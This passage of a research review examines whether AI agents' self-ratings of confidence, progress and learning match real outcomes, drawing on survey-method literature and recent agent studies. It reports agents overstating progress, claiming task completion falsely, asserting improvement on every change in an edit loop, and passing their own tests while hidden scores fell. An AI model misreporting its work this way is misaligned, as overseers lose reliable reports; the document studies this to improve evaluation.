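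People may judge their earlier selves harshly even when they haven't taken a course. In *From chump to champ* (2001), participants were more critical of their distant past selves than of their current selves, even where ratings made at the time showed no improvement. The paper attributes this to a wish to think well of oneself now. *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals* (2024) disputes that motive. Across six experiments with 1,796 participants, it found no evidence that people were flattering themselves, and it traced the harshness to the attributes that distinguish the past self from the present one, which tend to be negative. The cause hardly matters to a course evaluator, because a retrospective pretest comes out too low either way, but it matters more for extending the finding to AI agents. A bias that depends on self-esteem might have no counterpart in an agent,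 but a bias that comes from assuming that work leads to learning could, because that assumption is common in language models' training text.

The students in Howard's helping-skills course remembered their ratings accurately, but those in the study-skills course did not, and the courses differed in so many ways that it is hard to say why. Other studies don't settle whether people remember their ratings accurately. Babcock (1997), in *Retrospective pretests*, found moderate distortion in students' recall of how they had rated their academic abilities, and similar distortion for attitudes and moods. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* measures older hospital patients' recall bias and adjusts their retrospective ratings for it. This is reasonable, but it works only if errors in recalling an answer match errors in judging one's earlier condition.

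### The wish to show improvement

Some respondents may lower their retrospective pretest ratings to please whoever is asking, which psychologists call impression management. *The Retrospective Pretest: An Imperfect but Useful Tool* describes a "learning effect", in which participants report that they learned something to make the workshop leaders look good. Hill and Betz (2005) likewise included social desirability among the biases that evaluators should expect. In *Testing the Retrospective Pretest with High School Youth in Out-of-School Time Programs*, Young and Kallemeyn (2019) found a negligible difference between the two kinds of pretest, but their interviews revealed acquiescence, a tendency to give the answer that seems wanted. Similar averages therefore don't rule out this kind of bias.

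Taylor, Russ-Eft and Taylor (2009) describe a wider group of biases that inflate retrospective gains. According to the summary by Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) in *Measures of Program Effectiveness Based on Retrospective Pretest Data*, people may exaggerate a course's effect to justify the effort they put into it, assume that it worked because it was meant to, or exaggerate their improvement to make a good impression. In the model, assuming that the course worked is recall error, and trying to make a good impression is demand. Justifying one's effort could be recall error, if people convince themselves, or demand, if they convince only the evaluator.

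Nimon and colleagues mention people who distort their ratings on a conventional pretest to get into a course they want. An applicant who understates their ability in order to get a place, then rates themselves honestly at the end, will appear to have gained more than they did. They might rate their earlier ability more honestly in a retrospective pretest, because they already have the place.

The questionnaire's layout may strengthen these biases. For each item, Howard and colleagues had participants rate themselves as they were at present, then as they had been earlier, making the second rating in relation to the first. This encourages participants to use the same standard for both ratings, but it also lets them see how much improvement they are reporting. Nimon and colleagues assigned participants in rotation to four designs, which varied in whether participants took a conventional pretest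 and whether they gave the two later ratings on one form or two. A single form with the two questions next to each other gave the most biased measures of effectiveness, and separate forms gave the least biased.

### Comparisons with tests and untrained groups

Nakonezny and Rodgers (2005), in *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest*, ran one of the more useful studies of learning gains because it combined self-rated knowledge with a marked test, a memory check and an untrained group. The study included 124 students in an epidemiology course at a large public university in Texas and 116 in a health course that did not cover the same material. Students rated their knowledge of infectious disease epidemiology from 0 to 5 and took a test of ten multiple-choice questions. Some skipped one or both at the start of the semester so that the researchers could check whether answering early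 affected later answers, and they found that it had little effect.

In the epidemiology class, the retrospective gain correlated with the tested gain at 0.32 and the conventional gain at 0.26. Nakonezny and Rodgers take this as support for the retrospective version. But the difference is very small, and the two correlations come from different numbers of students. Only about half of those who took the test at the start had also rated themselves then, so the 0.26 is based on about 31 people. Both correlations are also so low that a teacher could learn little about an individual student from either gain.

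The results from the untrained class are harder to reconcile with response shift. Students in the epidemiology course rated their earlier knowledge 0.16 points lower in retrospect than they had at the time. If the course had made them stricter, students who never took it should have shown a smaller drop or none, but their drop was larger, at 0.30 points.

Nakonezny and Rodgers attribute the drop in the untrained class to acquiescence. These students received bonus marks for taking part and may have wanted to give the researchers a good result. They could see their current rating, so they could easily show progress by lowering the earlier one. But the epidemiology students had the same incentive and the same layout, so acquiescence could explain their smaller drop too. The researchers still interpret that drop as moderate evidence of response shift. Since the untrained class had a larger drop,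 none of the epidemiology students' drop can be clearly attributed to the course. The students were not randomly assigned to the two classes, which weakens the comparison but does not make the researchers' interpretation more convincing.

About a month later, the untrained students in this experiment tried to recall their original ratings. Their recalled ratings averaged 0.93, against a true average of 0.94, yet they had still lowered their retrospective pretest ratings. Accurate recall of the original rating therefore can't establish that a lower retrospective rating comes from a better standard. This weakens the memory check in Howard's helping-skills study but doesn't affect the judges' ratings of the interviews.

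The choice of pretest may make little difference to the average self-reported gain in factual knowledge. Schiekirka, Anders and Raupach (2014), in *Assessment of two different types of bias*, collected all three ratings from 83 medical students in a six-week course on the heart and lungs. The students rated themselves on 33 learning objectives, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). The researchers calculated gain as a share of the possible improvement, so a class that moved from 5 to 2 would have gained 75%. The average gain was 58.9% with the conventional pretest and 62.2% with the retrospective one. The two methods ranked the objectives almost identically, with a correlation of 0.975. The students took the course exam only at the end, so the study is better evidence of whether the methods agree than of which one is right.

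The change in ratings varied by objective, in a pattern the average doesn't show. Ratings worsened most in retrospect for arterial hypertension, from 3.58 to 4.56, and influenza, from 2.87 to 3.81. Both are familiar conditions that students might think they understood before the course. On seven objectives, students rated their earlier knowledge slightly better in retrospect than they had at the time, and all seven had started with an average worse than 5. This fits the idea that people overrate their knowledge of subjects they know a little about. Part of the pattern must come from the limits of the scale, since a rating close to 6 has little room to get worse. If the pattern is real and carries over to agents, it would matter most for tasks that resemble common examples in a model's training data, such as writing login code.

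In the following year's course, Schiekirka and colleagues randomly assigned 74 students to give the two ratings either side by side or on separate lists. The average gain was 67.4% with the side-by-side form and 66.0% with separate lists. Nimon and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction, but it is tiny.

Not everyone becomes stricter. *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning* compared conventional and retrospective pretests from 335 participants in practical medical courses. The two ratings differed significantly for 23 of 35 skills, and for 22 of those, participants rated their earlier ability higher in retrospect than they had at the start. A belief that courses improve people would lower the retrospective rating, so it can't explain this result. Perhaps the participants had expected the procedures to be harder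 than they were, in which case the conventional method would have overstated their gains. *Evaluation of a New Method for Assessing Change to Planned Job Redesign* found no response shift in an experiment in which 48 people worked at richer and poorer versions of a simulated job.

In patients recovering from surgery, *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* found larger improvements with retrospective ratings than with conventional ones, which is the more usual result. Without an outside measure of the symptoms, the difference could mean that the conventional method missed some of the recovery or that memory exaggerated it.

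### The continuing dispute

Hill (2020), in *Back to the future*, accepts that response shift exists but argues that it does not always occur, and that replacing the conventional pretest with a retrospective one often introduces new problems. Hill is particularly critical of claims that retrospective pretests are less biased, more accurate or necessarily better for evaluating a programme. The mixed results support this position. A retrospective pretest may correct a large error when a course changes how people understand a skill, but may create an error when their standards stay the same.

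Hill was responding to an article by Little and colleagues, who had defended the retrospective design as a valid alternative to the conventional one. UW–Madison Division of Extension goes further in *Retrospective Post then Pre* (2021), a guide for people who run educational programmes, claiming that the design "reduces or eliminates response shift bias". That is true if people apply the same standard to both ratings, but recall error and demand effects can still make the resulting gain wrong.

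The retrospective pretest is easier to defend on practical grounds. A single questionnaire at the end takes less time, and it can be used when nobody collected ratings at the start. *The Retrospective Pretest: An Imperfect but Useful Tool* argues only that the method is better than no evaluation or a final measure alone. In *Revisiting the utility of retrospective pre-post designs*, Geldhof, Warner and colleagues acknowledge the savings but call for pilot studies that combine ratings with other methods, which could show how participants in a particular programme understand the questions.

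Nakonezny and Rodgers favour the retrospective gain but advise collecting the conventional pretest as well, which is easy for software that already asks an agent for a rating at the start of each task. An evaluator with ratings of 4 before the work, 4.5 after it and 2.5 in retrospect would then report both a conventional gain of 0.5 and a retrospective gain of 2. To choose between them, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as marked tests before and after the work, and an untrained group's answers to the same three questions.

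## Agents' ratings before, during and after a single task

Several research groups have collected ratings from agents at different points in a task and compared them with the result. Most asked agents to estimate their chance of success, which depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on what the agent knows. An agent may know a codebase well and still have little chance of fixing a particular fault.

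Working on a task should also affect the two quantities differently. If agents learn, their knowledge ratings should rise on average. A forecast of success should already account for the work to come, so a well-calibrated agent's average forecast equals its success rate at both the start and the end, no matter how much the agent learns in between.

Suppose an agent solves five of ten tasks. At the start, it rates its chance at 0.50 on every task. Near the end, it rates five tasks at 0.80 and solves four of them, and it rates the other five at 0.20 and solves one. Its average rating is 0.50 both times, and both sets of ratings are perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and the gap between its average ratings for successes and failures grows from 0 to 0.36. The wider gap reflects what the agent found out, which can't be seen in the change in its average rating.

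Even when models rate themselves after a task, the results depend on what they are asked to rate. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models answer questions from 38 kinds of task and then rate their ability, understanding, effort and confidence from 1 to 10. Ability and effort ratings often predicted failure better than confidence ratings did. Ratings of ability and confidence were almost always too high, so findings of overconfidence probably apply to ability ratings too, but findings about how confidence changes may not. Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, came closer to collecting ratings of ability alone. They gave ten models a ten-item questionnaire on general self-efficacy in four conditions, one with no task and three with different kinds of task. Scores were stable on repetition but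 differed between conditions. However, the questionnaire covers general belief in one's ability to cope, not knowledge of a subject.

### Ratings of coding work at five points

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete before-and-after comparison. It covers three models run on a random sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks that usually require changes to several files.

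Each rating came from a separate instance of the same model, not from the agent that did the work. Before the work began, the rater could read the task and the code but could not run anything. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, it saw the steps the agent had taken so far. Afterwards, it saw the task and the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) and could explore the changed code.

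| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, with a bug-finding prompt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

(The bug-finding figures, and the before-work figures for GPT and Claude, are the published overestimate plus the success rate.)

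From start to finish, the average estimate rose by 3 points for GPT and fell by 22 for Gemini and 3 for Claude. Gemini's estimate became more accurate as it fell, because it started 77 points too high. A tool that measured learning by the change in estimates would show Gemini getting worse.

The apparent gain also depends heavily on the timing of the first rating. Between the 75% mark and the end, Claude's average rating rose by 44 points, to more than double its success rate. The last quarter of the work can't justify an estimate that high. The rating may have jumped because the final rater saw a finished patch without the false starts behind it, or because the mid-task prompt told raters to look for signs of confusion. Kaddour and colleagues did not vary these two conditions separately.

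The ratings were also poor at separating successes from failures. AUROC fell from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 after it for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini. Raters who had not seen a solution therefore did slightly better, but the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence intervals for Claude run from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. All three models moved in the same direction, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch did not clearly help.

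Seeing a solution might make a rating less accurate, as happened with a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The first rater put the chance of success at 45%, because the agent would need the exact name of an internal setting without a reference to check. The second rater saw a plausible patch and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent solution draws attention away from what made the task hard.

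During the work, estimates fell for 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. These declines did little to distinguish failures from successes, since average estimates for the two stayed within 0.05 of each other. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on tasks it solved (by 0.46) than on tasks it failed (by 0.38). Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the second.

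### Asking the rater to find bugs

In the bug-finding version, the prompt told the rater that its job was to find problems before asking it for an estimate. This lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

When success rates are this low, any change that lowers every estimate will improve calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared the drop in estimates for patches that worked with the drop for patches that failed.

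| Model | Drop on working patches | Drop on failed patches | AUROC, standard → bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

For GPT, the bug-finding prompt lowered all estimates by about the same amount and added no information. A simple statistical correction to the original estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failed patches than on successful ones, as expected if the raters were finding real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

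Some raters did find real faults. On a task in the Open Library code, a standard reviewer gave 85% to a one-line change that looked sensible. The patch failed, and the bug-finding reviewer had given it 25% after noticing that a later step would drop the new field from the output.

In the additive model from the first section, GPT's result looks like a change in strictness or demand, because the patch and the model stayed the same while the rating fell by about 0.12. But with the changed prompt, the raters also took 23.4 steps on average instead of 12.7, at more than twice the cost, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of wording. Prompts before and after the work need to match, because a standard question at the start and a bug-finding one at the end could turn a real gain into a reported loss.

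Separate instances gave the ratings, so these results are closer to peer review by a copy than to self-rating. Kaddour and colleagues checked on 25 tasks whether models favour their own work. GPT rated its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, which the researchers interpret as self-preference. But Gemini preferred GPT's patches too, rating them 91% and its own 72%. GPT had the higher success rate, so both models may have rated its patches higher because they were better.

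### When the working agent rates itself

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had agents rate their own chance of success after every tool call, meaning each command or piece of code they ran. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real programming jobs, with up to 70 tool calls per task.

All of the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The prompt told the agents that their estimates mattered, not their success on the task, and that being well calibrated was essential. The rise in overconfidence is therefore unlikely to come from an obvious incentive to look successful, although a habit from training could have the same effect.

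The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Their ratings therefore separated successes from failures better at first, but this separation fell below its starting level as confidence on the failed tasks reached similar levels. An early rise in a Sonnet agent's rating was better evidence of success than the same rise late in the run. Four of the ten models, all four from OpenAI, separated successes from failures significantly better after finishing than after the first tool call.

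Discussion between agents can also raise confidence without making it more informative. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents debated a question and reported their confidence as they went. Their confidence rose by 5.54 points when the final answer was right and by 10.49 when it was wrong, so the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed by about 5 points. Part of this narrowing may be a ceiling effect, since confidence in right answers started higher and had less room to rise.

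### Learning from earlier failures

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether feedback makes models more realistic about their own abilities. In a simpler experiment without feedback, models had predicted whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that a wrong prediction could be very costly. In the feedback experiment, each model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one such task, and estimated its chance of success before accepting or declining. An accepted contract earned a dollar if the code worked and cost a dollar if it didn't, and the results stayed in the model's context. The researchers chose the tasks so that, across runs, each model could solve half of those at every position in the sequence.

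At the ninth contract, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates a little but became much more selective, accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth contract. Its profits rose mainly because it took fewer contracts, not because it got better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero.

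Because the share of solvable tasks was the same throughout, this design is useful for studying whether models' standards change. If the earlier contracts didn't affect which tasks a model could solve, then a drop in its average rating wasn't caused by a loss of ability. The model could have adopted a stricter internal standard. It could also have learned that tasks in this series were harder than they looked, which would justify lower ratings without any change of standard. A third possibility is a demand effect, where the model lowers its ratings because the prompt seems to call for it. According to the prompt, accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident".

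Whichever explanation is right, the best-adapted models reported a loss. An agent in Empirica might likewise lower its "know" rating after finding out how often it fails at this kind of task. It would then report a negative gain even though it had learned something useful.

### Long searches

Confidence may become informative only when an agent is close to an answer. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied five models on difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches. Each agent rated its confidence at every step. Halfway through, the ratings' AUROC averaged at most 0.60. It was still below 0.70 when agents were 90% of the way through, then rose to 0.85 at the end.

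A low rating was a more reliable sign of failure at the end of a run than halfway through. Of the runs rated below 0.80 at the halfway point, 68% failed, only slightly more than the 62% failure rate for all runs. Of the runs with a final rating below 0.80, 95% failed, but these accounted for only 46% of all failures.

Li and colleagues attribute much of the delay to changes of direction. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It tried several combinations of clues, and its ratings fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. Then it found the right person and finished at 95%. The early ratings were for searches it later dropped. The example comes from the BrowseComp benchmark, where agents changed direction at least once in about 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run.

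Ratings became more closely related to the outcome after an agent's last change of direction, on easy, medium and hard questions alike. This may be because the agent had settled on a direction, or because it was closer to the end of the run and had more evidence. The analysis does not fully separate these explanations. Command-line tasks give some further support to the first, because agents changed direction less often there and the halfway AUROC was higher, at 0.66 to 0.78 for three models.

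It is not entirely clear whether average confidence fell in this study. It dropped from 77% halfway through the run to 65% at the end. But compared with the average over the first 70% of the run, final confidence was 15 points higher on correct runs and 6 points lower on incorrect ones. With a success rate of about 31%, those changes leave the overall average almost unchanged.

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues asked agents with each tool call how likely that step was to yield useful information, not how likely they were to answer correctly. A rating of 77% for the next search is therefore not necessarily overconfident in a run with a 31% chance of success. They also tried two wordings that asked about the final answer. With one model on two of the benchmarks, the ratings again distinguished poorly between successful and failed runs until near the end, so that finding is better supported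 than the apparent overconfidence halfway through.

The long-task study is the most encouraging of these results for reported gains, because final ratings moved in the right direction on both correct and incorrect runs. It also suggests that a baseline rating from early or midway through a search predicts almost nothing, so subtracting it from the final rating adds little information.

### Progress so far and the final outcome

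Empirica's scale for progress towards the goal is more like asking an agent how much it has done than asking for its chance of success. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked both questions during the same runs. They tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in a simulated home, such as finding and eating bread or cleaning a stain and then sitting down. At each step, the agent listed the requirements it had met and those it expected to meet by the end. It also judged whether its last action had brought progress, no change or a setback. The simulator recorded the correct answers.

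The researchers sometimes made things go wrong without an error message. A door might fail to open, or the agent might drop the object it was holding. Agents therefore had to check what had happened after they acted.

Agents first expected to complete nearly everything, then lowered their forecasts closer to what they actually achieved. All eight models judged the outcome more accurately after the task than before it, though still too optimistically. But agents increasingly overestimated their current progress as they worked. Late in the runs, their estimates exceeded actual progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

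Yang and colleagues suggest that current progress is easier to judge early in a task, when usually nothing is complete yet. Later, an agent must check which requirements it has met and whether those it met earlier still hold. The error in its ratings grows during the run, which inflates the reported gain.

Some of the error comes from individual steps, where agents often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. One had to wash its face and then eat bread, but picked up an aubergine, ate it, and reported progress with 96% confidence. Others counted opening a cupboard to look for something as progress, or claimed credit again for a requirement they had already met. Mistakes about the target object made up 71% of these false reports for one model and 67% for another. These exact shares are somewhat uncertain because GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the eight models tested, sorted the errors into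 categories.

Agents also missed setbacks. One agent dropped its bread and concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten, even though the bread was visible on the floor.

When agents left their forecast of the outcome unchanged, their confidence in it rose after both true and false reports of progress, though by less after false ones. When they revised the forecast alongside a false report, they raised their expected final completion by 30.6 percentage points on average, while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3. A log entry that describes work as progress can therefore affect later ratings even when the work achieved nothing.

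Agents can also underestimate their progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) asked agents in simulated customer service to label each reply with the stage the task had reached, and checked the labels against the state of the system. Over 87% of the labels from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were correct before the agents acted and after they finished, but under 12% were correct in between. Among the models that did worst mid-task, most wrong labels understated progress by naming a stage the task had already passed.

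Three newer models did better mid-task but were right only 48 to 64% of the time once the work was complete, and every time they were wrong at that point, they reported an earlier stage. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also overstated its progress in the simulated home, so the direction of error depends on more than the model. An agent that is too cautious to report a task as finished will understate its gain.

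Wang and colleagues also took away a tool the agent needed for an unfinished task and assigned the remaining step to another system. The task was still unfinished, but false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. This shows that agents' reports of progress can change sharply without any change in their actual progress. The agents may have taken "completed" to mean that their own part was over, which would resemble the gamma change described earlier, in which a respondent redefines what they are rating. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it made both changes at once.

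### Why confidence rises in some studies and falls in others

Much of the disagreement comes from calling several different measurements "confidence".

| Work | Who gave the rating | What they rated | Average as the work went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | A separate instance of the model | Chance that the patch would succeed | Fell until the 75% mark, then rose |
| Barkan and colleagues | The working agent | Chance of solving the task | Rose for Claude Sonnet models, fell for GPT-4o |
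| Li and colleagues | The working agent | Mainly the usefulness of the next step | Fell between halfway and the end |
| Yang and colleagues, outcome | The working agent | Requirements it expected to meet | Fell |
| Yang and colleagues, progress | The working agent | Requirements it had already met | Rose |

The ratings also started at different levels. Gemini's rating in the coding study started at 99%, which left it almost no room to rise. An estimate of completed work starts near zero, so almost any change is an increase.

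The working agent and a separate instance may also respond differently to the same evidence. Barkan and colleagues' agents had their own plans and earlier ratings in context and could have stayed consistent with them. Kaddour and colleagues' raters looked at another agent's unfinished work, with a prompt that mentioned confusion. This could explain why the Claude models' confidence rose in one study and fell in the other, but the studies also used different Claude models and tasks. Asking both kinds of rater the same question about the same runs would help show whether the kind of rater makes a difference.

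Even the pattern in discrimination can mislead, because runs differ in length and difficulty. Hathidara (2026) gives three reasons in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* why a step from a successful run may get a higher rating than a step from a failed one: the task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the run may be near its end. Only the second concerns what the agent has noticed about this attempt.

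Hathidara tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on recorded runs from three simulated environments. The model's stated confidence performed close to chance, with AUROC values from 0.46 to 0.58. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86. A confidence rating that simply drifted with the step number could therefore seem informative.

The remedy is to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step. When Hathidara trained the agent on the outcomes of its own runs, its ratings became more accurate, mostly because it could recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, and a change in its rating during an attempt would need to reflect that difference.

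## Claims of improvement over repeated work

Agents are often overconfident about single tasks, but their ratings could still track improvement between sessions if the overconfidence stayed constant. Empirica subtracts one self-rating from another, but none of the studies of repeated work described here does. They either compare related claims with outside measures, such as whether a change helped or how accurate the agent is in each subject, or measure improvement directly.

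### An agent that always claimed progress

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly edit a website to get more visitors to sign up. The agent could change the landing page, the sign-up steps and the marketing text. In each cycle, it made a change and gave its reasons. An evaluator then kept or undid the change, and the agent received feedback before the next cycle.

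The outside measure was a program that simulated visitors to the site. It calculated the chance of a sign-up from four features: whether the page clearly asked visitors to sign up, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. Each cycle of a run used the same simulated visitors, so chance could not make a harmful change look helpful. The agent didn't know the formula and had no network connection to the simulator.

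Park and Choi compared three evaluators. The first relied on the agent's own report and kept any real edit that came with a reason. The second was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the full files, the changes and its own past decisions. Park and Choi prompted it to demand evidence, reject by default and watch for decorative additions that make a page heavier. The third was the simulator, which kept a change only if sign-ups rose.

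Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed in all 54 that its change would raise sign-ups, but in 30 (56%), sign-ups fell or stayed the same. The table shows averages, from a starting point of 33.3 sign-ups.

| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes kept | Helpful changes kept | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
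| Stronger model | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The simulator's percentages are true by definition, because it used the outside measure to make its decisions. The stronger model's percentages come from only 10 unhelpful changes and 8 helpful ones, so it may have been no better than chance at telling them apart.

A claim that an agent makes about every change can't help anyone decide which changes to keep. But these claims were closer to forecasts than to reported gains. The agent's job was to raise sign-ups, so it had little reason to submit a change it expected to fail. It might have given different changes different ratings if asked for a number.

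The agent would also have been right to say that the site had improved since the start, because sign-ups finished at more than double their original level even when the evaluator kept every change. In one such run, sign-ups rose from 33 to 47, 95 and then 104 as the agent removed two steps, rewrote the landing page and removed a verification step. It then added endorsements and an email field, and sign-ups fell to 98, 97 and 91. Its claims were correct until it ran out of obvious improvements. If this pattern is common, claims of progress will be least reliable late in a long job.

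The stronger model approved a new banner and a list of benefits, which reduced sign-ups by 23, and rejected rewrites that would have added 15 and 16. Park and Choi argue that these mistakes came from a lack of information rather than ability, because nothing in the files showed how these visitors would react.

They tested this explanation with a task where success could be checked by reading the site. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The stronger model now kept no unhelpful changes, which is unsurprising because it had the same checklist as the outside measure. When the evaluator relied on the agent's report, half of the changes it kept were unhelpful. These changes did no damage but didn't meet any further requirements. The agent's reports were no more useful than before, even though they could be checked just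 by reading the site.

The experiment is a pilot with one agent model, and its 56% depends on the simulator's formula. If the formula had rewarded endorsements, more of the agent's claims would have been true. The formula also counts removing email verification as an improvement, even if some of the extra sign-ups would be fake. Park and Choi also changed their definition of false progress. Their draft plan counted only accepted changes that left sign-ups the same, and no evaluator accepted any of those. They then included changes that reduced sign-ups, which is sensible, but the headline comparison depends on the broader definition.

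The idea for the experiment came from a real consumer website that an agent had run for about six weeks and 61 cycles. The agent's own process accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while measures such as visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The process counted a new analysis as progress, so a cycle could pass without attracting any users.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

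Test results are usually better evidence than an agent's word, but they are weaker evidence when the agent writes the tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models write programs to play five Atari video games. Over ten rounds, each model could rewrite both its program and the tests it used to check it. The researchers also scored the programs on hidden games that behaved slightly differently from what the agent had seen, for example by sometimes repeating the previous move.

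All 35 combinations of model and game finished with at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but in 15 of them the program did worse on the hidden games than random play. GPT-5.5 finished with a perfect score on its own tests in every game, but its Pong program scored −21, the lowest possible, and its Seaquest program scored 0, while random play averages 68.4.

Some of this gap comes from the altered games, which the agents could not try. A perfect score on an agent's own tests also does not predict any particular game score. Cases where the hidden score fell but the agent's own score did not are clearer failures. In one run of Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found a good way to play and then edited it away. Its hidden score reached 17.6, dropped to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while its program continued to pass nearly all of its own tests.

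Stricter rules for the tests did not solve the problem. In one condition, agents could only make their tests harder, which does not necessarily make them more like the real game. In another, a new program had to beat a trivial one. Under each rule, four of six models had lower average hidden scores in Breakout than with no rule. Each condition had only three runs and the results varied widely, so the rules may not have done harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

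Using the agents' own tests to reject changes still prevented many losses in game score, even though a high score on those tests was a poor indicator of how well a program played. In a smaller Breakout comparison with four models, Guo and colleagues gave every condition the same number of proposed changes. The average final score was 7.7 when the software accepted every change, 13.9 when it used the agent's own tests to decide which to keep, and 15.4 when it used a hidden check.

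### Estimating accuracy from feedback

An agent could also learn how good it is from people's reactions to its work. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models, giving each one 50 sessions of 50 multiple-choice questions from 20 subjects such as anatomy and formal logic.

After each answer, a language model playing a user responded in ordinary language. This simulated user was an expert in three subjects, where its instructions were to confirm correct answers and correct wrong ones. In other subjects, it was supposed to accept correct answers and either accept wrong ones or express uncertainty. At the end of the session, the model being tested read a shortened record of the questions and feedback and estimated its accuracy in each subject. The researchers scored the estimates as follows:

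**score = 1 − average gap between estimated and actual accuracy across subjects**

Suppose a model estimates its accuracy at 0.80 for anatomy and 0.60 for logic, and its actual accuracy is 0.90 and 0.30. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.30. The average gap is 0.20, so the score is 0.80.

The models saw only the current question when they answered, so the feedback could not make them better at the subjects. This setup is useful for studying self-ratings because a model's estimates could change during a session while its ability stayed the same.

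Most models estimated their own accuracy less well after reading a session's feedback. The average score for these estimates fell from 0.747 with no history to 0.674 with the feedback. Scores fell for 15 of the 18 models, all except Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The median change was a drop of about 0.04, but five models dropped by more than 0.10. The table shows the three exceptions and the models with the largest drop (GLM-5) and the smallest (GPT-5.5). The last column is the score for guessing 0.50 in every subject.

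| Model | Questions correct | Score, no history | Score, after feedback | Score, always 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 95.8% | 0.904 | 0.568 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 0.858 | 0.844 | 0.570 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | 0.670 | 0.732 | 0.740 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 90.7% | 0.719 | 0.821 | 0.589 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | 0.316 | 0.414 | 0.562 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved from a very poor start. With no history, it underestimated its accuracy by 68 percentage points on average. Even after feedback, it would have done better by guessing 0.50 every time.

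The feedback gave the models little information. Sessions averaged 2.5 questions per subject, and the simulated users gave a clear verdict on 18 to 36% of answers, depending on the model. GLM-5's score after feedback was close to the score for always guessing 0.50, perhaps because it responded to the lack of a verdict with a middling estimate. These scores measure the size of the errors, not their direction, so they don't show whether models rated themselves higher or lower after a session.

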